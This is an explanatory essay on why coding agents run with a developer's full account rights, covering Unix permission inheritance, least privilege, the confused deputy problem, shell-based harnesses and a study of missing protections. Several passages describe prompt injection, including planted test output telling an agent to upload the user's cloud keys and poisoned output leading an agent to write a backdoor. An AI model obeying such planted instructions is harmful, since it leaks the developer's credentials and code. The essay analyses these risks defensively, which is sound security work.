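# Why coding agents run with the developer's full user rights by default

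## What a coding agent is and whose rights it uses

A coding agent is a language model plus a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands, step by step, to complete a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two examples. A developer starts the agent from a terminal, like any other command-line program, and types a request in plain English. The agent then works on the files in the folder where it was started. Unless something restricts it, the agent runs under the developer's user account, and the operating system gives it the same rights as the developer.

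The harness is the usual name for everything in a coding agent except the model: the loop, the tools, the permission checks and the interface. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, a research program called mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of Python and a single tool, which runs shell commands. The largest have about a million lines. All eleven are built around the same loop.

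### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes the loop in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness first assembles a prompt, the text the model works from. In Codex, the prompt contains general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note of the current folder and the developer's request. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message to the developer or a short piece of structured text requesting a tool call. In one of Bolin's examples, this text names the tool `shell` and gives it the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file's contents. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. A single request from the developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

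The model only produces text, usually on the provider's servers, and the harness turns that text into actions on the laptop. The operating system therefore grants rights to the harness, and the programs that the harness starts inherit them. Although a better or worse model uses these rights differently, they are the same whichever model the harness uses.

The harness adds whatever a command prints to the next prompt, so if a command prints a password, the harness sends it to the model's provider. The developer's request also ends up in the same prompt as text from files that the developer did not write and may never have read.

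### One request on one laptop

Suppose a developer called Maya works on a Linux laptop. Her current project, a web shop, is in the folder `~/shop`. A private repository for a different client is next to it, in `~/payroll`. The file `~/.aws/credentials` holds the keys to her employer's Amazon cloud account. Another folder holds her browser profile, including her history and cookies. She has also logged in to `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, so any `gh` command that runs under her Linux account acts on GitHub in her name.

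A careful developer could have a laptop like this one. The essay *Your coding agent has your keys* lists much the same things as normal contents of a developer's home folder, and adds the shell startup files where developers paste access tokens even though they know they shouldn't.

Maya opens a terminal in `~/shop`, starts a coding agent and types "fix the failing test". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for a nearly identical request: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Maya's agent has no sandbox, so it carries out these steps on her laptop, using five tool calls.

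| Tool call | What the task needed | What Maya's account allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the tests | Reading `~/shop`, starting the test program, writing some temporary files | Reading any of her files and connecting to any server, from inside the test program |
| 2. Search for the function that the error mentions | Reading `~/shop` | The same search through her whole home folder, including `~/payroll` and the cloud keys |
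| 3. Read the file that defines the function | Reading one file | Reading any of her files, including the browser profile |
| 4. Change two lines in that file | Writing to one file | Changing or deleting any of her files, including the startup file that her shell runs in every new terminal |
| 5. Run the tests again | The same as call 1 | The same as call 1, but now running code that the agent has just written |

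The agent had access to the payroll repository, the cloud keys, the browser profile and `gh` during all five calls, though none of the calls needed them. Anthropic openly includes "Any command you could run" in its list of what Claude Code can access.

Products do put checks on these rights. Current versions of Claude Code start in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions, while Codex has a sandbox for its shell tool. A classifier or an approval prompt affects whether the harness runs a command, but once the command is running, it has all of Maya's rights. A sandbox limits what the command can do while it runs.

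The middle column of the table is also less clear-cut in real work. If the test had failed because of a missing library, the agent would have needed network access to download it. If the test stored a file in the cloud, the agent might have needed the cloud keys. Nobody knows which permissions the agent needs until it has run the test and read the error, so it is hard to list the right ones in advance.

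### Ambient authority and least privilege

When the search program in call 2 opened a file, it gave the operating system the file's name and the kind of access it wanted. It did not present a credential or specify which of Maya's rights it meant to use. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, defined as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user", where the "user" is whatever program makes the request. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door either opens for a person or stays shut. Their technical example is `open()`, the function that Unix programs call to get at a file, which succeeds or fails without the caller choosing any credentials.

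The main alternative is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may access the object named in the ticket. An agent that worked only with capabilities might hold a ticket for `~/shop` but none for `~/payroll`. It then couldn't open the payroll folder, even if it knew the folder's name.

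Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper is also the standard source for the principle of least privilege. They wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone investigates the misuse of a privilege. The principle applies even when there is no attacker, as when a coding agent misreads an error message and deletes the wrong folder.

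A related rule in the same paper is that a system should deny access by default and then identify the conditions under which it permits access. Saltzer and Schroeder credited E. Glaser with suggesting this in 1965. They argued that if somebody forgets to grant a program access it needs, the program fails and its user complains. In a system that allows everything except a list of exclusions, a forgotten exclusion may go unnoticed because everything continues to work. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* that coding agents routinely reverse this default, since an installed agent starts with its user's access to files, credentials and the network.

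That is a fair description of Maya's laptop, but it does not settle whether the arrangement is a mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and a design that violates one deserves a careful review. Another of their eight principles is that protection must be easy to use, because otherwise people will not apply it routinely and correctly. An agent that began with no access and asked Maya about every file would follow the principle on defaults but would be hard to use.

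### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A program can also misuse its rights because somebody has tricked it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, which Hardy called "a nearly true story". Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also saved usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it the right to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

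Hardy thought the problem arose because the compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, but no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Tymshare could not make the compiler refuse all output files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to put them there. A list of forbidden file names would have needed an update whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy favoured capabilities, which work like tickets. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no ticket to give.

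The trick works on a language model with text alone. Willison (2022) named the technique prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after Riley Goodside published some examples. Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and output "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 did so. In the indirect form of the attack, the attacker plants the text somewhere the model will later read it. For a coding agent, that could be a source comment, a project file or the output of a tool. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a case very close to Maya's, in which a developer asks the agent to fix failing tests and poisoned test output leads it to write a backdoor into the source code.

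On Maya's laptop, the planted text could arrive in call 1. Suppose a library in her project prints a line during the tests with instructions to upload `~/.aws/credentials` to a certain web address as a required part of the fix. The harness adds the line to the prompt along with the rest of the output. If the model follows the instructions, its next tool call is a shell command that reads the file and sends it to that address. The operating system receives two ordinary requests from Maya's account, one to read a file she owns and one to open a network connection, and allows both because her account has permission to do both.

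Current models have no firm defence against prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases, by passing data separately from commands, but David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equally complete fix. The article calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit what a confused one can do.

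The comparison with Hardy's compiler is useful but a little loose. Hegelich and colleagues identify the agent's two masters as the person who installed it and whatever text it last retrieved. But Hardy's compiler held two sets of rights, whereas retrieved text, such as a line of test output, brings none, so all the authority the agent uses is Maya's. Her position is closer to a problem Hardy mentioned only in passing, that anyone who runs a program yields their authority to it. Trojan horses (harmful programs disguised as useful ones) depend on this. Maya's agent is not a Trojan horse, since its maker means it to be useful, but the wrong text can make it act like one.

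### Permission and authorization

Permission here means what the system allows, and authorization means what the user meant to allow. Older writing does not always make this distinction, and Saltzer and Schroeder use "authorize" for granting access inside the system. The everyday sense is more useful for coding agents because problems arise when an agent has permission to do something the user did not authorize. Maya authorized a repair to one test, but her account permitted edits to the payroll repository, a message to her colleagues through `gh`, and the deletion of her home folder. The agent could do any of these without an attacker's help if it guessed wrong about what the repair required.

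The operating system has a precise record of Maya's permissions, but the only record of what she authorized is the sentence "fix the failing test", which mentions no files, programs or servers. A person or program has to translate that sentence into permissions. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends basing permissions on the task, so that an agent fixing a failing test does not get write access to the pipeline, the automated system that builds and releases the software. *Authority Is Not a String* presents a working attempt called CapScope. At the start of the task, CapScope uses trusted input to set an upper limit on authority, then gives each of several cooperating agents only the part that its own step requires. The agent that reads the test output can run tests but cannot edit source code, which blocks the backdoor in the paper's example.

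Granting full rights is therefore one option among several. "Full user rights" means the rights of the developer's account, not those of the administrator. Maya's agent cannot read another user's private files or replace parts of the operating system, unless her account can obtain administrator rights without a password. That limit protects less than it may appear to, because nearly everything of value on a developer's laptop belongs to the developer, and the cloud keys give access to systems well beyond the laptop. "By default" means before the developer has changed any setting. The question is why a program that acts on a model's decisions should start with all of its user's rights when a typical task needs only a small part of them, and whether the reasons are good.

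## How an operating system passes a user's rights to every program

A developer's laptop gives almost every program she starts her full user rights, so a coding agent gets the same rights as her text editor. The agent's maker does not have to request these rights or write any code to obtain them. Linux and macOS take this design from Unix, which Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie developed at Bell Labs around 1970. Windows differs in the details, but the result is much the same.

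### Login, fork and exec

Unix gives each user a number, the user ID. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls access to files and hardware. It keeps a user ID for every process, which is a running program together with its memory and open files.

The operating system sets the user ID at login. *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, 1974) describes how this worked on typewriter terminals. The `init` program created one process for each terminal, and that process asked the user to log in. After the user typed a valid name and password, the process switched to the user's folder, set its own user ID to the user's, and ran the shell, the program that reads and runs typed commands. Modern laptops with graphical login screens also set the user ID at login.

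Everything the user starts afterwards inherits the user ID through two system calls, which are requests from a program to the kernel. One of them, `fork`, copies the process that calls it. According to *fork(2)* in the Linux man-pages, the standard Linux reference manual, the new process (the child) is an exact duplicate of its parent except for a list of differences, such as its process number, timers and memory locks. The user ID is not on that list, and *credentials(7)* in the same manual confirms that a child gets copies of its parent's user and group IDs.

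The `exec` call replaces a process's code and data with those of a new program. The process still has the same owner, and it normally keeps its current folder and open files.

The shell uses `fork` and `exec` to run a command. It creates a copy of itself with `fork`, the copy calls `exec` to become the program the user asked for, and the original waits for that program to finish before it prints a new prompt. The user doesn't enter a password again, and the shell doesn't specify which rights the new program should have.

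The main exception is the set-user-ID program, which its owner has marked to run with the owner's user ID, whoever starts it. Ritchie and Thompson's example was a program that keeps an accounting file which no other program may read or change. Linux keeps several user IDs for each process to support this. The real user ID shows who owns the process, the effective user ID determines what it may do, and a saved ID lets the program switch between the two users' rights. The `sudo` command, which runs other commands with administrator rights, is a set-user-ID program. Such programs have authority from two sources, like Hardy's compiler at Tymshare. Ritchie and Thompson left it to the program to check who had started it.

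In principle, an agent's maker could use the same feature to take rights away, by making the harness a set-user-ID program owned by an account with fewer rights. This would be a poor barrier, because the real user ID would still be Maya's, and Linux lets a set-user-ID program switch its effective ID back to the real one.

### How the kernel checks a file

Each file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits. Three bits say whether the owner may read, write and execute the file, and there are three more for the group and three for everyone else. The Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* sets out the check. If the process's effective user ID is the same as the file owner's ID, the kernel uses the owner's bits. If not, it looks for a match with the group, and failing that it uses the bits for everyone else. The kernel also checks that the process may search each folder along the path. The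 administrator account, root, bypasses these restrictions. (Linux actually compares a separate filesystem user ID, but this is nearly always the same as the effective one.)

The rule has barely changed in fifty years. The 1974 version had only six permission bits, which covered the owner and everyone else. *On the Security of UNIX*, an old paper from the Unix manuals, describes the same comparison with groups included.

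Suppose Maya's cloud keys are in `~/.aws/credentials`, and the file has the permissions `rw-------`, which let only its owner read or write it. These permissions are usually recommended for a file of secrets, and they keep out every other ordinary account on the laptop. They don't keep out the agent, because it runs with Maya's user ID. Maya could remove her own permission to read the file, but any process with her user ID could restore it, since a file's owner may change its permission bits.

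Outgoing network connections don't normally go through this kind of check. A remote web server has no owner or permission bits on Maya's laptop, so the kernel has nothing to compare her user ID with.

### One user ID from the terminal to the test script

Suppose Maya's user ID is 1000, as is common for the first account on a Linux laptop. When she asks the agent to fix the failing test, the first tool call produces a chain of processes, each starting the next.

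| Process | Who or what chose the program | User ID |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal window | Maya, by clicking its icon | 1000 |
| Shell | Maya's account settings | 1000 |
| Coding agent | Maya, by typing its name | 1000 |
| Another shell, for the tool call | The programmers who wrote the harness | 1000 |
| Test runner | The model, in the text of its tool call | 1000 |
| Script that prepares the test data | Whoever wrote the project's test configuration | 1000 |

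Maya deliberately started the agent, but she may never have seen the script in the last row, which could have arrived with a colleague's changes that morning. The script can still read the payroll repository because the kernel applies the same test to all six processes.

If Maya types `cat ~/.aws/credentials` and the agent runs the same command a minute later, a shell starts `cat` each time, and `cat` makes a system call to open the file. The user ID, the file's owner and the permission bits are the same both times, so the kernel gives the same result. As *Your coding agent has your keys* points out, Unix file permissions are based on users and groups, not intent.

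The kernel does record each process's parent, so an investigator who looked in time could trace the second `cat` back to the agent. But the file check doesn't use this record, and the link to the agent is easily lost, because the kernel gives a process a new parent when its original parent ends. The record also doesn't show whether Maya wanted the command, since she might have asked the agent to run exactly that line.

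Unix treated typed and stored commands alike from early on. In Ritchie and Thompson's example, the same three lines assemble, rename and run a program, whether a person types them or the shell reads them from a file. They presented this as a convenience, and automation on Unix has depended on it ever since. A kernel that gave typed commands more rights than other commands would break many scripts.

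### What else a shared user ID allows

Programs under one account most obviously share files, but they can also reach several other things, some of which matter more to a developer.

Environment variables are named pieces of text, such as `GITHUB_TOKEN=...`, that a process carries. A child process inherits a copy of its parent's variables, according to the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*. If Maya's shell startup file sets an access token, the agent and the test script each get a copy unless a program along the way removes it. She could instead set the variable for a single command by putting `NAME=value` in front of it, but she would have to do so each time.

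A program can also read environment variables that it didn't inherit. Linux provides a file for each process that contains the environment the process started with. The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* describes the access check on this file, which normally lets programs under the same account read it. So the agent may be able to read a token that Maya set only in a different terminal window.

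Local sockets are connection points through which programs on the same machine exchange data. A local socket often appears as a file, and on Linux a program needs write permission on that file to connect, according to the Linux man-pages' *UNIX(7)*. The program at the other end can get the caller's process, user and group IDs from the kernel. If it checks only the user ID, it will accept the coding agent as Maya.

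The most important example for developers is probably `ssh-agent`, which has nothing to do with AI. It holds the private keys that a developer uses to log in to other machines, and by default it keeps them until it exits or the user removes them. Other programs find its socket through an environment variable. OpenSSH's *ssh-agent(1)* manual page warns that although other ordinary accounts cannot use the socket, root or "another instance of the same user" can easily abuse it. Maya's coding agent runs as the same user, so it could use her keys to log in to a company server without reading the key files, even if she had protected those files with a passphrase.

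Programs also inherit the user's group memberships. Many developers on Linux belong to the `docker` group so that they can run containers (packaged programs with their own view of the file system) without typing a password. Membership usually lets developers, and agents running under their accounts, obtain root's rights, because they can start a container that has write access to the whole disk.

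Signals are short messages that can stop or end a process. For an ordinary program, the Linux man-pages' *kill(2)* gives a rule much like the one for files, in which the sender's real or effective user ID must match the target's real or saved one. The agent can therefore end Maya's editor, her browser or the database she is testing against. A program can also signal every process it has permission to reach, with a few exceptions, by giving `-1` as the process number, so one wrong command could close most of her session.

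Memory is the one area where some Linux systems have narrowed the traditional rule. Debuggers use the `ptrace` system call to inspect and change another process's memory. Traditionally, most processes with the same user ID could do this to each other. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* describes this as a troubling weakness, and gives the example of an attacker who takes over a chat program and then extracts credentials from the same user's browser or login sessions. Yama is an optional security module with four settings. Setting 0 keeps the traditional rule, setting 1 normally lets a process attach only to its descendants, setting 2 reserves `ptrace` for administrators, and setting 3 blocks it for everyone. Some programs, including `ssh-agent`, opt out of inspection whatever the setting.

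At setting 1, Maya's coding agent could debug the test runner, which it had started, but couldn't attach to her browser. This improvement is limited because the agent could still read the browser's profile folder on disk.

### What the design assumes about programs

The rules suited the computers that Ritchie and Thompson had. Several people shared one machine, which cost as little as $40,000, and each had files that the others should not be able to change. There were about 40 Unix installations, and Bell Labs staff had written all of the main programs. The danger was other users, so accounts protected people from one another, and the kernel treated a program as acting for whoever had started it.

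Ritchie and Thompson sometimes limited what people could do on the system, and they set those limits through accounts. The password file could name a program to run at login in place of the shell. Users of a secretarial editing system went straight into the text editor, and people who logged in to play chess or blackjack could do nothing else. Ritchie and Thompson write that it "proved desirable to allow a temporary escape" from the editor so that its users could run the formatting program and other utilities.

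A personal laptop, by contrast, has one user, who runs hundreds of programs written by strangers. *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* (Alpert, 2025) notes that separate user accounts do act as a security boundary, but that in practice everyone does all their work under a single account, so there is no other user for the boundary to separate them from.

The assumption that a program acts for its user was already false for viruses and for legitimate programs that an attacker had taken over. It holds fairly well for a text editor, which opens the file the user picks. It is less reliable for a coding agent, even when the agent is working normally, because a model decides what to open, partly based on text that other people wrote.

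Maya could create a second account for the agent. The kernel would then block it from opening her private files, using the separation between accounts that already exists. People do run agents this way, but she would have to share `~/shop` between the two accounts, sort out the ownership of every file the agent created, and give the second account its own settings and logins.

### Phones and separate identities for apps

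Android uses the Linux kernel, and `fork` and `exec` work the same way there, but Android normally gives each app its own user ID when it is installed. The kernel's ordinary file check, which once kept two employees out of each other's folders, therefore keeps a game out of a banking app's data. Anything the game starts inherits the game's ID. An app needs permission to use the camera or read the contacts. On the iPhone, third-party apps share a user account, but the system achieves a similar result by confining each one to its own storage area.

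Phone makers could give each app its own identity and private storage because they were starting afresh, with few old programs to support and app stores full of software from unknown developers. Desktop programs constantly work on each other's files. Maya edits a source file in one program, compiles it with another and uploads the result with a third. If these programs were separated the way phone apps are, she would have to arrange access at every step. That is a good reason to let programming tools share a project folder, but a weaker reason to let them share her cloud keys and browser profile.

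### Partial exceptions on macOS and Windows

Apple has added some per-app control on top of the Unix rules. When a Mac app asks for permission to use the camera, the request comes from a system called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024) explains that TCC also covers the microphone, location, photos, contacts, calendars and some folders. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) lists the protected locations in macOS Tahoe, which include Desktop, Documents, Downloads, cloud storage, removable and network drives, and Time Machine backups. A project in `~/shop` and the keys in `~/.aws` are outside these locations.

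Even for the protected folders, a command-line agent doesn't normally get its own prompt. TCC follows the chain of processes upwards until it finds an app that is responsible for the request, which for a command in a terminal window is the terminal. Qt's *the curious case of the responsible process* demonstrates this with a small test app that requests calendar access. The prompt shows the test app's name when the user opens the app from Finder, the Mac's file browser, but shows the name of the terminal program, iTerm, when the user starts it from a terminal.

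The same thing happens with folders. In the Apple Developer Forums' *Which application is taken in consideration with TCC*, a user was surprised that an app started from Terminal could use Terminal's access to Documents without a new prompt. An Apple engineer confirmed the general idea of "responsible code" but avoided the details, which are complicated and may change. If Maya had a Mac and had given her terminal access to Documents two years ago, a coding agent she started from that terminal today would have access too.

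Apple seems to be extending the per-app approach. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* describes an undocumented change in macOS 27 that protects the data folders of a hand-picked set of ordinary desktop apps. The change was discovered when Terminal lost access to a Firefox profile. The same protection would block an agent running in that terminal, even though the agent runs under the user ID that owns the profile.

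Windows uses access tokens instead of user IDs alone. When Maya signs in, Windows creates a token that identifies her account, groups and special privileges. Each program she starts normally gets a copy of its parent's token, and Windows checks that token against a file's access list when the program tries to open the file. An administrator gets two tokens, a limited one for everyday use and a full one that Windows uses only after a consent prompt. The prompt protects the system's files and settings, but an agent with the limited token can still read the user's documents and keys.

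A Windows program can also start another program with a restricted token, and some packaged apps on Windows and Linux run with their own identities or limits. In each case, somebody has specified the limits. A harness that starts a command without specifying any, which takes a line or two in most programming languages, passes on everything described above, so even a harness as small as mini-SWE-agent can do anything on the laptop that Maya can.

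An agent therefore has full user rights unless its maker restricts them. To do that, the maker has to choose a mechanism, such as a separate account or a sandbox, work out which files, variables, sockets and servers a programming task needs, and handle the commands that fail when that list is wrong. Users can't easily do this work themselves. Alpert complains that there is no good way to give an agent access to everything on a laptop except the password manager, the bank account, the cloud credentials and the keys in environment variables.

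## Why coding agents are built around the shell

Maya's agent could, in principle, fix her test with three narrow tools: one that reads files in `~/shop`, one that edits them and one that runs the project's tests. Each tool would need only a small part of her rights. Most coding agents have tools like these, but they also have a shell tool, which accepts any command line and can start any program on the laptop. In the smallest harnesses, the shell tool is the only one. A shell tool saves the harness's maker a lot of work and suits the way models write, but it makes it hard for the harness to hold back any of the rights that the operating system has given it.

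### The case for one general tool

In early 2024, the usual way to give a model a new ability was to write a tool for it. A programmer chose the tool's name and inputs, and the model called it by producing text in a fixed format, often JSON. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed CodeAct, a method in which the model writes short Python programs instead. Their reasons also apply to shell commands. Models are trained on large amounts of code, whereas somebody has to prepare examples of a new tool format. A program can pass one tool's output to another, or repeat a step for every item in a list, within a single action. The model can also use existing software packages without anyone writing an integration for each one.

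Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. Code had the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of them. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74% of the tasks with code, 54% with plain-text calls and 52% with JSON. In a separate test of tasks that needed only one call, the same model was more accurate with JSON than with code (83% against 77%). For that model, at least, code's advantage seems to have come from combining tools rather than from greater familiarity with code.

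The shell is particularly good at combining programs. Suppose the agent needs to run only the test files that mention a function called `total_price`. It can do this in one line with `grep -rl total_price tests | xargs pytest`. Here `grep` finds the files, and `xargs` passes their names to the test runner, `pytest`. With separate search and test tools, the model would have to call the first, read the list and then call the second, perhaps once per file. Maya's agent can also use `git`, `gh` and her database client straight away, because they are already on the laptop and the model can write their commands.

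Claude Code grew out of an experiment with terminal access. In *Claude Code*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, lead engineer Boris Cherny describes an early version that ran in a terminal and commented on the music he was playing. He then let it use the terminal and write code, and "suddenly, it just felt very useful". Cherny thinks of Claude Code as a Unix utility, a small program that people combine with other programs.

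### From SWE-agent to mini-SWE-agent and Pi

In 2024, purpose-built tools still beat the plain shell. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues argued in *SWE-agent* (2024) that language models needed their own interface to a computer, just as programmers benefit from a good editor. They tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 bugs from real Python projects. It fixed 11% with only a Linux shell and 18% with their purpose-built commands.

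The SWE-agent paper identified several problems with the shell, most of which concerned feedback. A shell prints nothing when an edit succeeds, and it accepts an edit that breaks the file. SWE-agent's edit command replaced a range of lines, showed the result and rejected changes that introduced certain syntax errors. Without this command, the success rate fell to 10.3%. The search command returned at most 50 results and, if there were more, displayed a message asking for a narrower search. But another search tool, which showed results one at a time as a human's editor might, led to a lower score than having no search tool, because the model looked through every match.

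SWE-agent kept the shell and added these commands to it. They helped the model avoid mistakes but did not reduce what it could do.

Once models had improved enough to manage without the special editor, members of the same team built mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is bash, a widely used shell. SWE-bench, the benchmark project behind those 300 bug fixes, now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models on equal terms, with "just a bash shell and a problem".

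In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Zechner (2025) describes building Pi, a minimal harness for everyday use. Pi has four tools: `read`, `write`, `edit` and `bash`. Its general instructions and tool descriptions total fewer than 1,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Zechner argues that current models have had so much training on coding tasks that they already understand what a coding agent does, and that longer instructions add little.

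He also objects to how many tokens it takes to describe narrow tools. A popular add-on for controlling a web browser has 21 tools, whose descriptions take up 13,700 tokens in every session, even if the agent never opens a browser. Zechner prefers to write a small command-line program with a page of instructions, which the agent reads only when it needs the program. Pi has no special feature for starting a second agent, since the model can start another copy of Pi from bash.

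### What minimal designs score now

Recent results suggest that extra tools add little to a strong model's success rate. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris et al., 2026) tested agents on 53 tasks from the development of SGLang, a program for running language models. With mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 75.5% of the tasks on average over three runs. Neither model did better in its own maker's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6% in Codex, and Opus 5 solved 69.8% in Claude Code. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores is well within the uncertainty of a test this small.

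*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which three open-weight models attempted the same 642 tasks in three harnesses. OpenCode, like Pi, offers separate tools for reading and editing files as well as a shell.

| Model | Solved with mini-SWE-agent (bash only) | Solved with Pi | Solved with OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
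| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The harness made little difference for the two stronger models. It mattered more for Inkling, which scored almost six points higher with bash alone than with Pi's four tools. Across all the runs, the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task. Token use varied more between harnesses. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million with Pi, although GLM-5.3 used about the same amount in every harness.

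The gap between harnesses was much wider for older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. For Claude Opus 4.5, it lists 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% with OpenHands, a far more elaborate system. According to the survey, the scores AI companies publish for their own harnesses are consistently higher than the best open-source scores, so careful engineering of the harness may still improve results.

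The two 2026 experiments show that a strong model with a shell gains little from narrow tools, so agent makers have little reason to build many of them. Every harness in the experiments had a shell, so the comparisons cannot show how an agent would do without one. To replace the shell, a maker would have to supply everything it provides, for every kind of project.

### What the shell does to the agent's authority

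Suppose the maker of Maya's agent gives it a `run_tests` tool whose only input is the name of a test. The harness checks that the test exists in `~/shop` and starts the test runner with a fixed command. With a shell tool, the model would write the command itself.

| Situation | With `run_tests` | With a shell tool |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can request | One of the project's tests | Any command line |
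| What the harness can check first | Whether the test exists | The text of the command, from which it must work out the effects |
| Planted text tells the model to upload Maya's cloud keys | The tool has no input for this | One command line is enough |
| The test needs a missing library | The test fails and Maya has to step in | The agent installs the library and tries again |
| What the test code can do once it runs | Anything Maya can do | Anything Maya can do |

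A narrow tool lets the model request only one kind of action, while the shell tool lets it request anything the developer's account allows. If an agent has both, the narrow tool's limits give no protection, because the model can use the shell instead.

Narrow tools help less in the last row, because the test runner is an ordinary process with Maya's user ID, whichever tool started it. If the agent can also edit files in `~/shop`, it can write a test that reads the cloud keys and then call `run_tests`. Together, a tool that writes code and a tool that runs it give the agent nearly the same power as a shell. Zechner makes a similar point when he defends Pi's lack of approval prompts. An agent that couldn't run the code it wrote would be safer, but it couldn't check its own work.

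Narrow tools therefore limit an agent's authority best when the harness does all the work itself, such as reading a file or searching a folder. They limit it much less when the tool starts a program whose behaviour depends on files the agent can change, which is the normal case in programming.

### *Ring-0 by Default*

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats the coding agent as an operating system. It argues that a modern agent does an operating system's job in three respects: it shares the machine's resources among several activities, controls access to them through a fixed set of tool calls, and keeps information from one session to the next. The paper then examines which of an operating system's protections the agent also has.

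The title refers to a processor's privilege levels. The kernel runs in ring 0, where it can do anything, and ordinary programs run in a less privileged ring. The phrase is a metaphor, since a coding agent on Maya's laptop has her rights, not the kernel's. Li and colleagues mean that the agent has no less privileged level inside it for handling untrusted text, such as a web page or test output.

They took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation, source code and the research literature.

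| Verdict | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | 11 | The agent has essentially the same mechanism |
| Degraded | 26 | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another route avoids |
| Missing | 65 | They found no counterpart |
| Mutated | 14 | The mechanism exists but works differently, so the usual reasoning about it fails |

They also marked nine mechanisms as raising new problems, such as limits on tokens, which are a computing resource and also cost money. Most of the missing mechanisms are protections, including separate privilege levels, resource limits, a way to undo a half-finished series of changes, and a log that the agent cannot alter. Only four of the 11 full matches are protections, and all four, including sandboxing, work at the boundary between the agent and the computer.

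Li and colleagues separated real protection from the degraded kind using three requirements that James Anderson set out in 1972. An access control mechanism must check every relevant access, resist tampering by the program it controls, and be simple enough to verify. A sandbox around the whole agent meets all three requirements, but a rule in the agent's instructions, such as "stay in this folder", meets none of them, because the model may not follow it and other text in the prompt may override it.

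Li and colleagues tested 25 of the mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each run used a fresh container with no internet access. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls, which showed whether the harness would block an action regardless of what the model decided. In others, a real model made the decisions, usually in five runs per case. The results matched the earlier analysis for 16 mechanisms and made it more precise for seven. For the other two, the rating changed from missing to degraded.

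Checks in individual tools do not restrict the shell, and this is the result most relevant to Maya. A harness can make its file-reading tool reject any path outside `~/shop`, but that check is code inside one tool. A command from the shell tool opens files by calling the kernel and never runs that code. By contrast, the kernel applies a check on the process to every file that the process and its children try to open, whichever tool started them.

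Li and colleagues also found that sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task, inherit their parent's permissions. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. The harness passes permissions to sub-agents much as `fork` passes them to child processes. If Maya's agent starts a helper just to summarise a log file, the helper has far more authority than it needs.

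The study tested only one model and particular versions of the three products, without their interactive interfaces. The result about the shell comes from approve-all mode, which has no approval prompts. By default, Codex ran commands in a kernel sandbox and Claude Code relied on approval prompts, so the result does not show that an agent could leave its workspace freely under normal settings. The study did not measure how often attacks succeed.

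The count of 65 should also be read with care. Li and colleagues reached 84 of their 116 verdicts by analysis alone, and they selected the 25 mechanisms for testing deliberately rather than at random. The missing mechanisms include crash reports and a debugger, whose absence hardly endangers Maya's files. Some others, such as memory limits, already exist in the operating system, where a user or the agent's maker could apply them. The finding about where checks are placed is more useful than the total, because it explains why a harness with many sensible checks can still leave the agent with almost all of the user's rights.

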